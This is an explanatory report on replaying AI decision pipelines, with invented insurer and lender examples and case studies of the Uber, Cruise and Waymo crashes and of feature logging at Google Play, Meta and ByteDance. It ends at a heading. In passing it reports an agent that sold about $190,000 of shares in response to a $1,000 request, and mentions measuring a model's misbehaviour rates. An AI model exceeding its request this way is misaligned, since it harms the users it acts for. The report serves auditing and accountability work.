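# Replaying AI decision pipelines: reproducing how an input was built and comparing it with alternatives

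## Replay, input construction and baseline alternatives

Replaying an AI decision means rerunning the recorded software steps that led to it and comparing the result with the record. The technique matters because in most deployed AI systems, other software first gathers the data, discards most of it and arranges the rest into an input. A model or a rule, the deciding component, then turns that input into a decision. An auditor who studies only the model will miss a document that the earlier steps dropped.

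The interest in data flow comes from research on accountability. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) observed that debate about accountable algorithms dealt mostly with machine-learned models. The systems around those models pass data between components run by different organisations, and people usually lose sight of the data once it moves from one organisation to another. They proposed recording "decision pipelines", meaning the inputs to a decision, its nature and its downstream effects. A regulator can learn from such a record which organisation supplied a faulty figure. To find out whether the figure affected the decision, someone has to build the input differently and run the decision again.

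### From raw data to a decision

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to approve or deny claims. (The insurer and its numbers below are invented.) The pipeline's sources are the claimant's letters, medical reports and an adjuster's notes. A selection step picks the records relevant to the claim, and an ordering step ranks them. A shortening step cuts or summarises them until they fit the model's length limit, which is measured in tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). A formatting step adds headings and the insurer's instructions. The model then processes the finished text and returns "approve" or "deny".

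Working systems follow much the same order. In the coding agent that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, one component receives the user's query, another selects material for the model, and a third compacts that material to fit a token budget before the model runs. The agent then adds the result of each turn to the stored session. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the input as *C* = *A*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). The assembly function *A* joins components such as instructions, retrieved documents, tool definitions, memories of earlier sessions and the user's request, and *C* must fit within the model's length limit.

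Their formula serves the search for the best input. An audit starts from an input that already exists and looks for what produced it, so it helps to write the causes out separately:

*x* = *B*(*d*, *c*, *r*)

Here *x* is the built input, *d* the source data as they stood at the time, and *c* the code with its settings. The last term, *r*, covers whatever the software left to chance, such as a random sample, an arbitrary tie-break or the wording of a machine-written summary. The deciding component *M* usually adds a chance element of its own, *e*, because language models sample their words:

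*y* = *M*(*x*, *e*)

What the system "saw" or "perceived" means *x*, the data that reached the deciding component. Neither word refers to an inner experience or to the model's internal representations.

### Three questions about one decision

The decision *y* is weak evidence about *x*. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a purchasing agent that both end in approval. In one, the agent reads a current supplier alert, applies the valid policy, gets a successful budget check and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out, and an informal override leads to the approval. An auditor who sees only the decision cannot tell these runs apart.

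An audit can ask:

- What was the input? This needs a stored copy of *x*, complete and in the form in which the deciding component received it.
- Why did the software build it that way? This needs the stored ingredients *d*, the code version and settings *c*, and the random choices *r*. The investigator runs *B* again and checks the result against the stored copy.
- Would another construction have changed the decision? This needs a second input, *x*′, and a fresh run of the deciding component on both *x* and *x*′.

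People easily confuse replay, input construction and baseline alternatives. A stored prompt may show that a medical report is missing, but not whether the search failed to find it or the shortening step cut it. Faithfully rebuilding the input shows which of these happened, but we still wouldn't know whether the model would have decided differently if the prompt had included the report.

*BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) makes similar distinctions within software that turns years of sensor readings from buildings into test tasks for AI agents. "Selection replay" reruns the filters on frozen source data with frozen settings to check whether the same tasks come out in the same order. "Artifact replay" recomputes the chosen tasks' contents, including tool outputs and reference answers, from the source readings. "Trajectory rescoring" applies the frozen scoring code to an agent's stored messages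 and tool calls without running the agent again. If a replay doesn't match the record, this separation helps to locate the fault in selection, construction or scoring.

Kim and Lee rebuilt all 532 tasks byte for byte. As they state, the rebuild starts from an already normalised catalogue of sensors, so an error in compiling that catalogue would reappear in every replay. None of the operations regenerates a model's answers, so they show how the input and the score were produced but not what a model would have done with a different input.

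A faithful rebuild also requires more than the documents. Pang and colleagues list the conditions to fix in what they call a replay contract: the decision and its cut-off time, the knowledge, policies and human roles in force, the configuration of agents and tools, and the environment. The investigator records anything that cannot be fixed as a possible source of divergence. In one of their tests, a detector that compared only the recorded structure of two runs classed all 40 tool timeouts as harmless, because that structure did not include the tool's state. Another test had 90 cases that could not be settled from the structure alone. The detector recognised 60 of them with the contract's information, and the remaining 30 once verification results were added. The cases were constructed, so these rates may not hold in live systems, but there too a comparison cannot reveal a difference that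 nobody recorded.

Few existing records come close to supporting this kind of replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored a small collection of agent traces on whether an investigator could replay a decision under changed permissions, policies or monitoring. None of the traces met all the preconditions.

### Exact and distributional replay

A language model can return different answers to the same text, so rerunning the deciding component may not reproduce its original decision. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore separates two standards.

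Exact replay reproduces every step of the original run bit for bit. It requires the full state of the software, including the position of any random number generator. Distributional replay reproduces only how often each outcome would occur in the original system, so single runs may differ. It requires repeated runs, unchanged reruns to compare them with, and a margin, fixed in advance, for how much the outcome rates may differ. The claim that "this run would have ended in approval" needs exact replay, while the claim that "approval would have been more likely" needs only distributional replay. A saved file guarantees neither kind of replay, since a restored state that looks identical can still run differently.

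Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats a prompt sent again next month as a new experiment, because hosted models drift. Many tools replay stored answers instead. The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole request. When a replay produces the same request, the system returns the stored response without calling a model. A strict mode stops the replay at the first event that differs from the record. This is a good test of the code around the model, but it cannot show what the model would do with another input, because a changed request has a different hash and therefore no stored response. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) defines replay as rebuilding the authoritative history of events and does not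 require a model to produce the same words twice.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, use "cut-point replay", which runs chosen steps live and takes the outputs of the rest from the record. One of their six test incidents concerns an agent that sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. Replaying every step from the record repeats the sale regardless of any changes to the code, but when the order-placing tool runs live, a safeguard added after the incident blocks the sale. Chawla and Koul simulated the model calls, so their result supports the replay mechanism but doesn't show how a live model behaves.

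Pang and colleagues describe three ways to treat tools in a replay. Reusing a tool's recorded response tests everything downstream of the tool. Running a read-only copy of the tool also tests the tool's state copied into the replay environment. Replacing the tool with a stand-in that returns a chosen failure tests how the pipeline handles that failure.

Distributional replay can also produce large errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared rates of misbehaviour with those in live use. The model and the source of conversations were the same, so the gap measured how far the rerun environment departed from the live one. This departure accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. When the researchers predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour from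 its predecessor's conversations, their largest error was 21-fold, and they estimate that it would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect rerun environment. An investigator who doesn't rerun the pipeline with its input unchanged may easily mistake this kind of error for an effect of the input.

### The effect of a construction

Let *Y* equal 1 if the insurer's model denies the claim and 0 if it approves. The effect of a construction is the difference in expected outcome between the actual input and a baseline alternative, that is, a stated other way of building the input:

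effect = E[*Y* | *x*] − E[*Y* | *x*′]

The expectation averages over the randomness in the deciding component. If constructing the input also involves randomness, and the investigator wants to judge the construction rule rather than a single input, the expectation must also average over *r*.

In the invented case, five records compete for 1,200 tokens.

| Record | Tokens | Place by recency | Place by relevance |
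|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 500 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 600 | 5 | 1 |

The insurer's code fills the space by recency. Records 1, 2 and 3 take 400 + 300 + 500 = 1,200 tokens, and nothing else fits. The baseline alternative fills the space by relevance, in the order 5, 2, 4, 1, 3. Records 5, 2 and 4 take 1,100 tokens, and the 100 left over are too few for record 1 or record 3. The investigator runs the model ten times on each input. The model denies the claim 9 times with the recency input and 4 times with the relevance input.

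The estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points more denials. If the runs are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10 + 0.4 × 0.6/10) ≈ 0.18, and the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or 0.14 to 0.86. That formula is unreliable with so few runs. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 0.08 to 0.75, and Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The input's construction therefore probably matters, but its effect could be anything from slight to very large. Forty runs per input with the same proportions would narrow the first interval to 0.32 to 0.68.

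Even exact denial rates would give only a range for the chance that this claimant would have been approved with the other input. Suppose each of 100 sets of random draws is applied to both inputs, and the recency input yields 90 denials while the relevance input yields 40. Of the 90 denials, at least 50 must become approvals with the relevance input, because it yields only 40 denials, and at most 60 can, because it yields only 60 approvals. The chance that the claimant's denial would have been an approval is therefore between 50/90 and 60/90, or 56% and 67%. More reruns would estimate the two rates more precisely but would not reduce this range to a single value.

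The experiment also does not show which record was responsible, because records 5 and 4 replaced records 1 and 3 and the text became 100 tokens shorter at the same time. Nor does it show which decision was right, since record 5 might be the decisive medical report or a forged receipt.

### Choosing the baseline and changing one thing

"The recency rule caused the denial" is an incomplete claim until someone states what the rule is being compared with. Filling the space with the shortest records first would select records 4, 2 and 1, at 900 tokens, and might produce a third denial rate. Including no records at all might produce a fourth. Each comparison has its own effect, and all of them can be correct. An investigator who picks the baseline after seeing the results can pick a convenient one, which is a reason to name the baseline beforehand and justify it. The justification could be, for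 instance, that it is the previous version of the code or the rule in the insurer's manual.

Suppose the investigator had changed the ordering and also replaced the software that summarises the records, and denials had again fallen from nine to four. The fall could be due to either change alone or to both together. To find out which, the investigator needs to test four inputs: the original, one with only the new ordering, one with only the new summaries, and one with both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp set a strict rule for isolating causes in AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps. If an explanation attributes an outcome to one item in the agent's history, the investigator should restore the saved state, change only that item, and let the same agent continue from there.

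A saved state can include details that are easy to overlook. The physics simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), for example, saves how long objects have been touching as well as their positions and velocities, because many of its puzzles define success as sustained contact. Two branches from the same snapshot share an identical past and differ only in the deliberate change. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* cautions that a branch with one declared change does not by itself establish a cause, and that a study must still state its controls, repeats and possible confounders. This caution applies to both simulators and agents.

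One change in the code can also change the input in several ways. Reordering the insurer's records replaced two of the records in the input, because their order determined which ones fit within the token limit. Finding the responsible record would require replacing one record at a time, for example by using records 1, 2 and 4 in place of 1, 2 and 3.

### The feedback limit

The insurance claim ends with one decision, but many systems act, receive a response and act again. Suppose that, with the relevance input, the model asks the claimant for a further medical report. The original record contains no such report because nobody asked for one. Recorded data stay valid only until the first action that differs from the original run, since a different action would have changed what came next. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls that point the "first deviation". If the run continues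 beyond it, an investigator generally needs new runs, sufficiently similar logged cases or bounds on what could have happened.

Network engineers ran into the problem with video streaming. A streaming player chooses a picture quality for each piece of video, and engineers test new ways of choosing by replaying recorded download speeds. This assumes that the change under test does not affect the recording, which Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, call the "exogenous trace" assumption. Download speeds violate it because a player that requests smaller pieces may get lower speeds on the same connection, partly because the network protocol takes time to discover how much capacity is free. Alomar and colleagues tuned one quality-choosing algorithm and compared it with another, BBA. Plain replay predicted that the tuned version would have 1.34 times BBA's stall rate, but in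 live use on Puffer, a video-streaming testbed, it had 0.7 times that rate. Their method uses data from a randomised trial to estimate the hidden condition of the network, which the player does not affect, and then predicts the speeds that the new choices would have produced.

Conversations have the same weakness, because users respond to what the assistant writes. In the benchmark *TurnFlow* (2026), a language model plays the user and reacts to the model under test. The researchers took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the failing model the user messages recorded with the passing one. This turned 45.8% of failures into passes. When the passing model received the messages recorded with the failing one, 54.2% of passes became failures. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received user messages from its own earlier run. Since the researchers picked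 scenarios on which the models disagreed, the two larger figures do not estimate how often replay misleads in general. Still, the contrast with 3.6% is hard to explain unless the recorded messages reflect the model that prompted them. The effect would have been hard to see in average pass rates, which on 200 matched cases were 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with a simulated user that reacted to the model.

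Some researchers accept this limit and narrow their claims. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) alters an assistant's earlier replies and replays the user messages as recorded, so its results hold for that sequence of messages and exclude any later adaptation by the user. Williams and colleagues keep the recorded conversation up to a user's message and regenerate only the next response, so they need no later user turns. They acknowledge that this misses how user and model adapt to each other over several turns and may not reproduce the state of tools. A coding agent can make many tool calls in a single response, so they had another model simulate the tools, giving it the original results. This helped less when the model generating the new response took a substantially different path.

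## The 2018 Tempe crash: what an automated car recorded about a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing the car's driving software and had put an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it, but the employee spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's log of how its software had labelled the woman and the path it had predicted for her. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified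 her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

Uber later ran newer software on the circumstances of the crash and reported that the newer software would have braked in time. The log is good evidence of the car's input, but Uber's comparison is much weaker evidence of why the car failed.

### How the car built its picture of the road

The car's main sensors were a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and the unit on the roof reached more than 100 metres in every direction. Radar does the same with radio waves and reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam. The software merged the data from all three types of sensor into one set of tracked objects, a step called fusion. It gave priority to certain sensors' tracking and to more recent observations.

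For each object, the software then worked out:

- a classification: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown;
- a tracking history, made up of the places where it had already detected the object;
- a goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to keep travelling along that lane;
- one or more predicted paths, based on the goal and the tracking history.

The motion planner, the deciding component here, changed the car's speed or steering if an object's predicted path crossed the car's own. In the notation of the insurance example, the sensor readings are *d*, the objects with their predicted paths are *x*, and the software between them is *B*.

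The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains a rule that was central to the case. When the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. A single position contains no information about movement, so the software had to base the new prediction on the object's goal. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's way.

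The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

### From 5.6 seconds to 1.2 seconds before impact

The NTSB's timeline lists each change in the classification and the predicted path. An entry holds until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
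|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | No |
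| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Fully |

The woman was walking across the road throughout. Radar detected her first and estimated her speed, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history or known velocity. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software changed her label to "vehicle" and again treated her as static. By 3.9 seconds, she had kept that label long enough to have a short history, and the software predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the left lane. Over the next second or so the label switched several times, and each switch made the software treat her as static again, as did the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

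Discarded history does not explain the whole sequence. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds the label stayed at "other", and the software treated any object with that label as static, regardless of its history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had a full second of her sideways movement to use, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The assigned goal seems to have outweighed the movement. Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough, although a longer history might have changed the prediction, and the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on more factors than its timeline lists.

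At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", treated her as static and planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds it labelled her a bicycle again and placed her predicted path fully in the car's lane, which ruled out the steering plan. It had apparently still not predicted that she would cross. The software could assign a bicycle detected in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane, and she was now in the car's lane.

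The braking rules determined what the car did next. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. The software classed the situation as an emergency and, as designed, suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was concerned about false alarms. Since the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software then planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The supervising employee took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

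The NTSB named the employee's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, not the tracking rule. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### How the investigators got the record

Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the logged data, including when the car detected the woman, how it classified her and which paths it predicted for her. At the investigators' request, Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators used the sensor output to build the timeline. As the NTSB describes it, the playback showed recorded data without rerunning the software, so it was not a replay.

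Investigators could check Uber's record of the car's motion against data from control modules fitted by Volvo, which built the car. The modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their motion figures agreed with Uber's. But they didn't record how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the investigation depended on Uber's log for the labels and predicted paths.

Video could not have replaced that log, because the woman becomes visible on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after radar detected her. An auditor with only the footage might have concluded that the car had no earlier warning. The recording from a separate dashboard camera also understates what a person could have seen. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found considerably better visibility than it shows.

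### The rerun with later software

The NTSB asked Uber how its changes since the crash would have affected the outcome, and Uber ran a simulation with a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version would have detected the woman and classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software would also have predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB's final report, the simulated car avoided the crash.

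The reports do not make clear what input the simulation used. According to the NTSB's technical report, Uber simulated "the sensor data from the crash". The final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, with the environment and the woman's known positions. These could be two descriptions of one procedure, but what the result shows depends on which input Uber used. If the new software processed the original lidar, radar and camera data, the result at 88 metres is evidence that it could recognise this woman in these readings. If Uber instead placed a modelled pedestrian at her known positions, the result depends partly on how recognisable the modelled pedestrian was.

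Suppose that Uber did use the recorded data. The result then supports the claim that the September version, taken as a whole, would have recognised her sooner. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because the new version differed from the old one in many ways:

- It kept an object's earlier positions after a change of classification.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
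- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it could brake hard even when that would only soften a collision.
- It allowed braking to build up four times as fast.
- It contained what the NTSB calls "other changes", without listing them.

The change to the tracking rule may also have contributed little to the reported result. The old rule discarded an object's history when its label changed. If the September software classified the woman as a pedestrian at 4.5 seconds and kept that label, the old rule would not have discarded her history after that point. Even the old software could predict a crossing from the velocity of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. Better classification alone might therefore explain the whole improvement, but none of the changes that the NTSB describes in detail is to the classifier. The improvement may have come from a revised fusion step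 or from the unlisted changes.

The new goal for pedestrians raises a similar problem because it applies only to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the crash software never gave the woman that label. Adding the goal to the old software would therefore probably have changed nothing. However, one sentence in the NTSB's final report attributes the missed classification to the absence of a crosswalk. If location did influence the label, the goal and the classification are harder to separate.

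The feedback limit applies once the simulated car brakes, because its sensors would then have recorded the woman from other distances and angles. This is a modest problem for the claim that the car would have avoided her. Under the old limits on braking, a car at about 44 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes, and the car was nearly 80 metres away four seconds before impact. The software would only have had to keep treating her as a hazard while the car slowed. That is plausible, but the recording cannot confirm it.

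A more serious weakness is that Uber chose the software version, ran the test and reported the result. Uber had stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, so it had a stake in the result. The NTSB describes no independent repeat of the test, and no run of the unchanged crash software to check that the simulation could reproduce the original errors. The agency concluded only that some of the changes "could have directly affected the outcome".

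### Isolating the tracking rule

To find out what the tracking rule contributed, an investigator would start by running the software version installed in the car, 2018.071.3p1, unchanged on the stored sensor data. Its labels and predicted paths should match the log. If they don't, the rerun environment differs from the car, and the investigator needs to find out how first.

The investigator would then change the one rule, so that an object's earlier positions survive a new classification, and leave the classifier, the goals and the braking rules alone. They would compare when each version first predicts that the woman's path will enter the car's lane. The original run predicted this 1.5 seconds before impact, and only a partial entry. With the old braking limits, the car needed a little over two seconds to stop short of her. If the altered version predicted the crossing three seconds before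 impact, the car would have had enough time to stop because of the rule change. If the prediction still came at 1.5 seconds, keeping the earlier positions would not have helped on its own.

This experiment needs only recorded data because it ends before the car acts on the new prediction. Neither Uber nor the NTSB reported such an experiment.

Working out what would have happened after braking started requires a simulation or a staged test. Volvo simulated the crash with its factory-fitted emergency braking active, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The simulation covered 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In 17 of them, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, a straight path and a constant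 walking speed, and Volvo had a stake in the result.

Thatcham Research, a British organisation, then staged the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This supports Volvo's result without relying on Volvo's model of its own sensors. But both tests compare Uber's system with Volvo's braking, so they provide no evidence about the tracking rule.

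### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A different labelling error had serious consequences in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

After a collision, Cruise's software would either pull the car out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on the point of impact and other features. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, states that the software wrongly classified this collision as lateral and ordered the car to pull over.

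*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from a two-part report that Cruise commissioned. The technical part is heavily redacted. The front bumper touched the pedestrian first. The software's tracking of her had become intermittent two seconds before impact, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. At such close range, the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, which contributed to the wrong label. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. A camera on the car's left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

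The alternative is easier to test in San Francisco than in Tempe, where the software had to predict where someone would go and revised its prediction many times. In San Francisco, a single label describing something that had already happened fed directly into the choice between moving and staying put. An investigator could run the corrected collision detector on the data recorded up to the stop and see whether the software still ordered a pullover. If it didn't, the investigator wouldn't need to work out what the car's sensors would have recorded further down the road.

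Cruise stated in its filing that, with the updated software, the car "would have remained stationary". The company had reviewed past driving data and run extensive simulations of similar situations, but it does not say in the filing which test supports the statement about this crash. Koopman notes that a mapping error helped to set the car moving, an error that Cruise leaves out of its description of the defect. Replaying the crash with only the impact label corrected would show whether that change was enough to keep the car still.

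Koopman also objects that the technical report is inconsistent in the standard it holds the car to. The car could have avoided touching the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as she entered its lane, so by the standard of a machine's reaction time it braked too late. Here the technical report compares the car with a reasonable human driver, who could not have reacted so fast. Elsewhere it defends the car's acceleration towards the woman in the crosswalk by citing the software's confidence that she would be out of the way in time. Each standard may be defensible, but switching between them can excuse almost anything. Koopman's reconstruction is also limited because he had to assume that the redacted passages do not contradict the visible ones.

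### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Public documents from recent US investigations of Tesla and Waymo include several claims by the manufacturers about what other software or a human driver would have done. The documents do not describe an investigator rerunning recorded sensor data.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents involving Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. Tesla had begun to update the software meant to detect poor camera visibility, and its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine, which could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to no crash at all. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling also prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so NHTSA believes that some may be missing from the count. Outsiders can check very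 little of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its car with a hypothetical human driver after the car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure depends on the hypothetical driver's reaction time, which the quoted statement does not include. The NTSB's preliminary findings drew on video from a school's surveillance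 camera and from the car, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

Another Waymo case began, as in Tempe, with how software predicted what others on the road would do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. The software already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. After an August 2025 release changed the prediction method, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as being in the way and needing to move. Waymo validated a fix and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, along with other improvements to their behaviour around school buses.

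In 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency noted that most of the incidents had occurred after the date of the remedy. This casts doubt on the fix, but the later incidents may have had a different cause.

One of them clearly involved a remote assistant's answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video evidence to reconstruct an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A replay of the car's sensor data would be incomplete without that answer, because it was part of the input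 to the car's decision to move. An investigator who had both could change the "No" to "Yes", keep everything else the same, and see whether the car stayed stopped in the replay.

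## Google Play, Yahoo and Bing: logging features and the probability of each choice

Web services make choices millions of times a day, and between 2010 and 2017 engineers at Yahoo, Microsoft and Google published much of what is now standard advice on logging them. A log must include the features, which are the computed values the model received, such as an app's average rating. It must also record the options the system could have chosen and the probability of choosing each one if engineers want to estimate how another rule would have performed.

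### Google Play's missing features

Google Play's recommender suggests apps to people who open the store's home page. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes it as two steps. A retrieval step narrows a catalogue of over a million apps to a short list, and a model then scores each app on the list using features of the app and the user's situation. Google trained the model continuously on hundreds of billions of examples.

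TFX, Google's platform for building and running machine-learning models, computes summary statistics for each dataset, including how many examples contain each feature. Google Play's engineers compared the statistics of the serving logs with those of the same day's training data. A few features were always present in training and always missing from the logs, so the model had apparently learned to use values it did not get in live use. Engineers call this gap training-serving skew. When Google Play removed it in a randomised online experiment, the install rate on the store's main landing page rose by 2%.

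Baylor and colleagues do not name the features or give a margin of error. In the abstract they attribute the 2% more generally to better analysis of data and models, but in the case study they attribute it to this one repair.

Summary statistics are good at exposing a feature that is missing everywhere, but much weaker for auditing one decision, because two sets of values can have the same distribution and still differ for every user. TFX removes one source of difference by exporting the data transformation code with the trained model, so that training and live use run the same code, but that code produces a different result if the data have changed in the meantime.

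### Recomputing an old value

Take an invented lender whose model refuses credit when a customer's balance is below $400. The model makes its decision on 5 March.

| Entry | Takes effect | Reaches the database | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 1 March | 1 March | +$500 |
| Card payment | 3 March | 3 March | −$200 |
| Salary | 6 March | 6 March | +$1,000 |
| Correction: the card payment was only $50 | 3 March | 7 March | +$150 |

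On 5 March the model receives 500 − 200 = $300 and refuses. An auditor who adds up all the entries on 10 March gets $1,450. Leaving out entries that took effect after 5 March gives $450, the customer's true balance on that date, but the model never received that figure. To get $300, the auditor must also leave out entries that reached the database after 5 March. An auditor who used $450 would wrongly conclude that the model had broken its own rule.

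Reading data as they stood at a past moment is called point-in-time lookup. As the example shows, it needs two dates for each entry. Some systems also define exactly where the time window ends. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a design for detecting money laundering, counts only payments earlier than the one being examined, excluding any in the same millisecond. Developers write this rule once, and the system compiles it into three programs, for historical, streaming and live data. They can then test whether the programs agree.

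Even a correct lookup may not return what the model received. Many companies keep an offline store of features for training and a separate online store for live decisions, and the online store can lag behind. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) notes that point-in-time methods keep later information out of the training data but do not measure how stale a live value was. If the lender's online store had last updated on 2 March, the model would have received $500, even though a correct lookup in the main database would return $300.

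The safest remedy is to save every value at the moment of decision. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale*, describe this as the industry standard for recommender systems. But it uses a lot of resources when the input includes a user's whole history, because every request copies that history again. At Meta, where they work, storing and preparing the data eventually used more resources than training the models.

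Meta's newer system saves only the most recent events in full. For older events, it logs a start time, an end time, the number of events and, optionally, a checksum (a short code computed from the data that almost certainly changes if the data change). The training software later fetches the events between those times from a shared archive. Guo and colleagues argue that this restores the original input because events are only ever added to a history, whereas software may overwrite an ordinary feature such as a balance.

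Their own system doesn't quite meet that condition. A daily job removes archived events linked to deleted content or accounts, so an auditor who rebuilds an old input after a deletion may get a shorter history than the model received. A checksum would reveal the mismatch but could not restore the events.

Actions that arrive late can also make the rebuilt history differ from what the model received. In *USDB*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an example from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A user performs actions at times 0 to 8. The model receives actions 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, because 4 and 5 are still in transit. The system saves 6, 7 and 8 in full and logs the time range 2 to 8. When the training software later fills in the rest from that range, it adds actions 4 and 5, which the model never received. ByteDance therefore numbers every action on arrival and logs the range of arrival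 numbers as well. Actions 4 and 5 have numbers above that range, so the rebuilt history leaves them out. Meta's full copy of recent events should prevent this error when delays are short, but a time range alone would not exclude an action that arrived days late.

Arrival numbers don't help if the database keeps only a running summary. Suppose it stores the longest time a user watched a video, and a late report raises that figure from 2 to 5. Filtering can't recover the 2 unless the system has kept the individual reports or an older version of the summary. Zhu and colleagues' system can keep both, for a period that each application sets.

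### Yahoo's random articles

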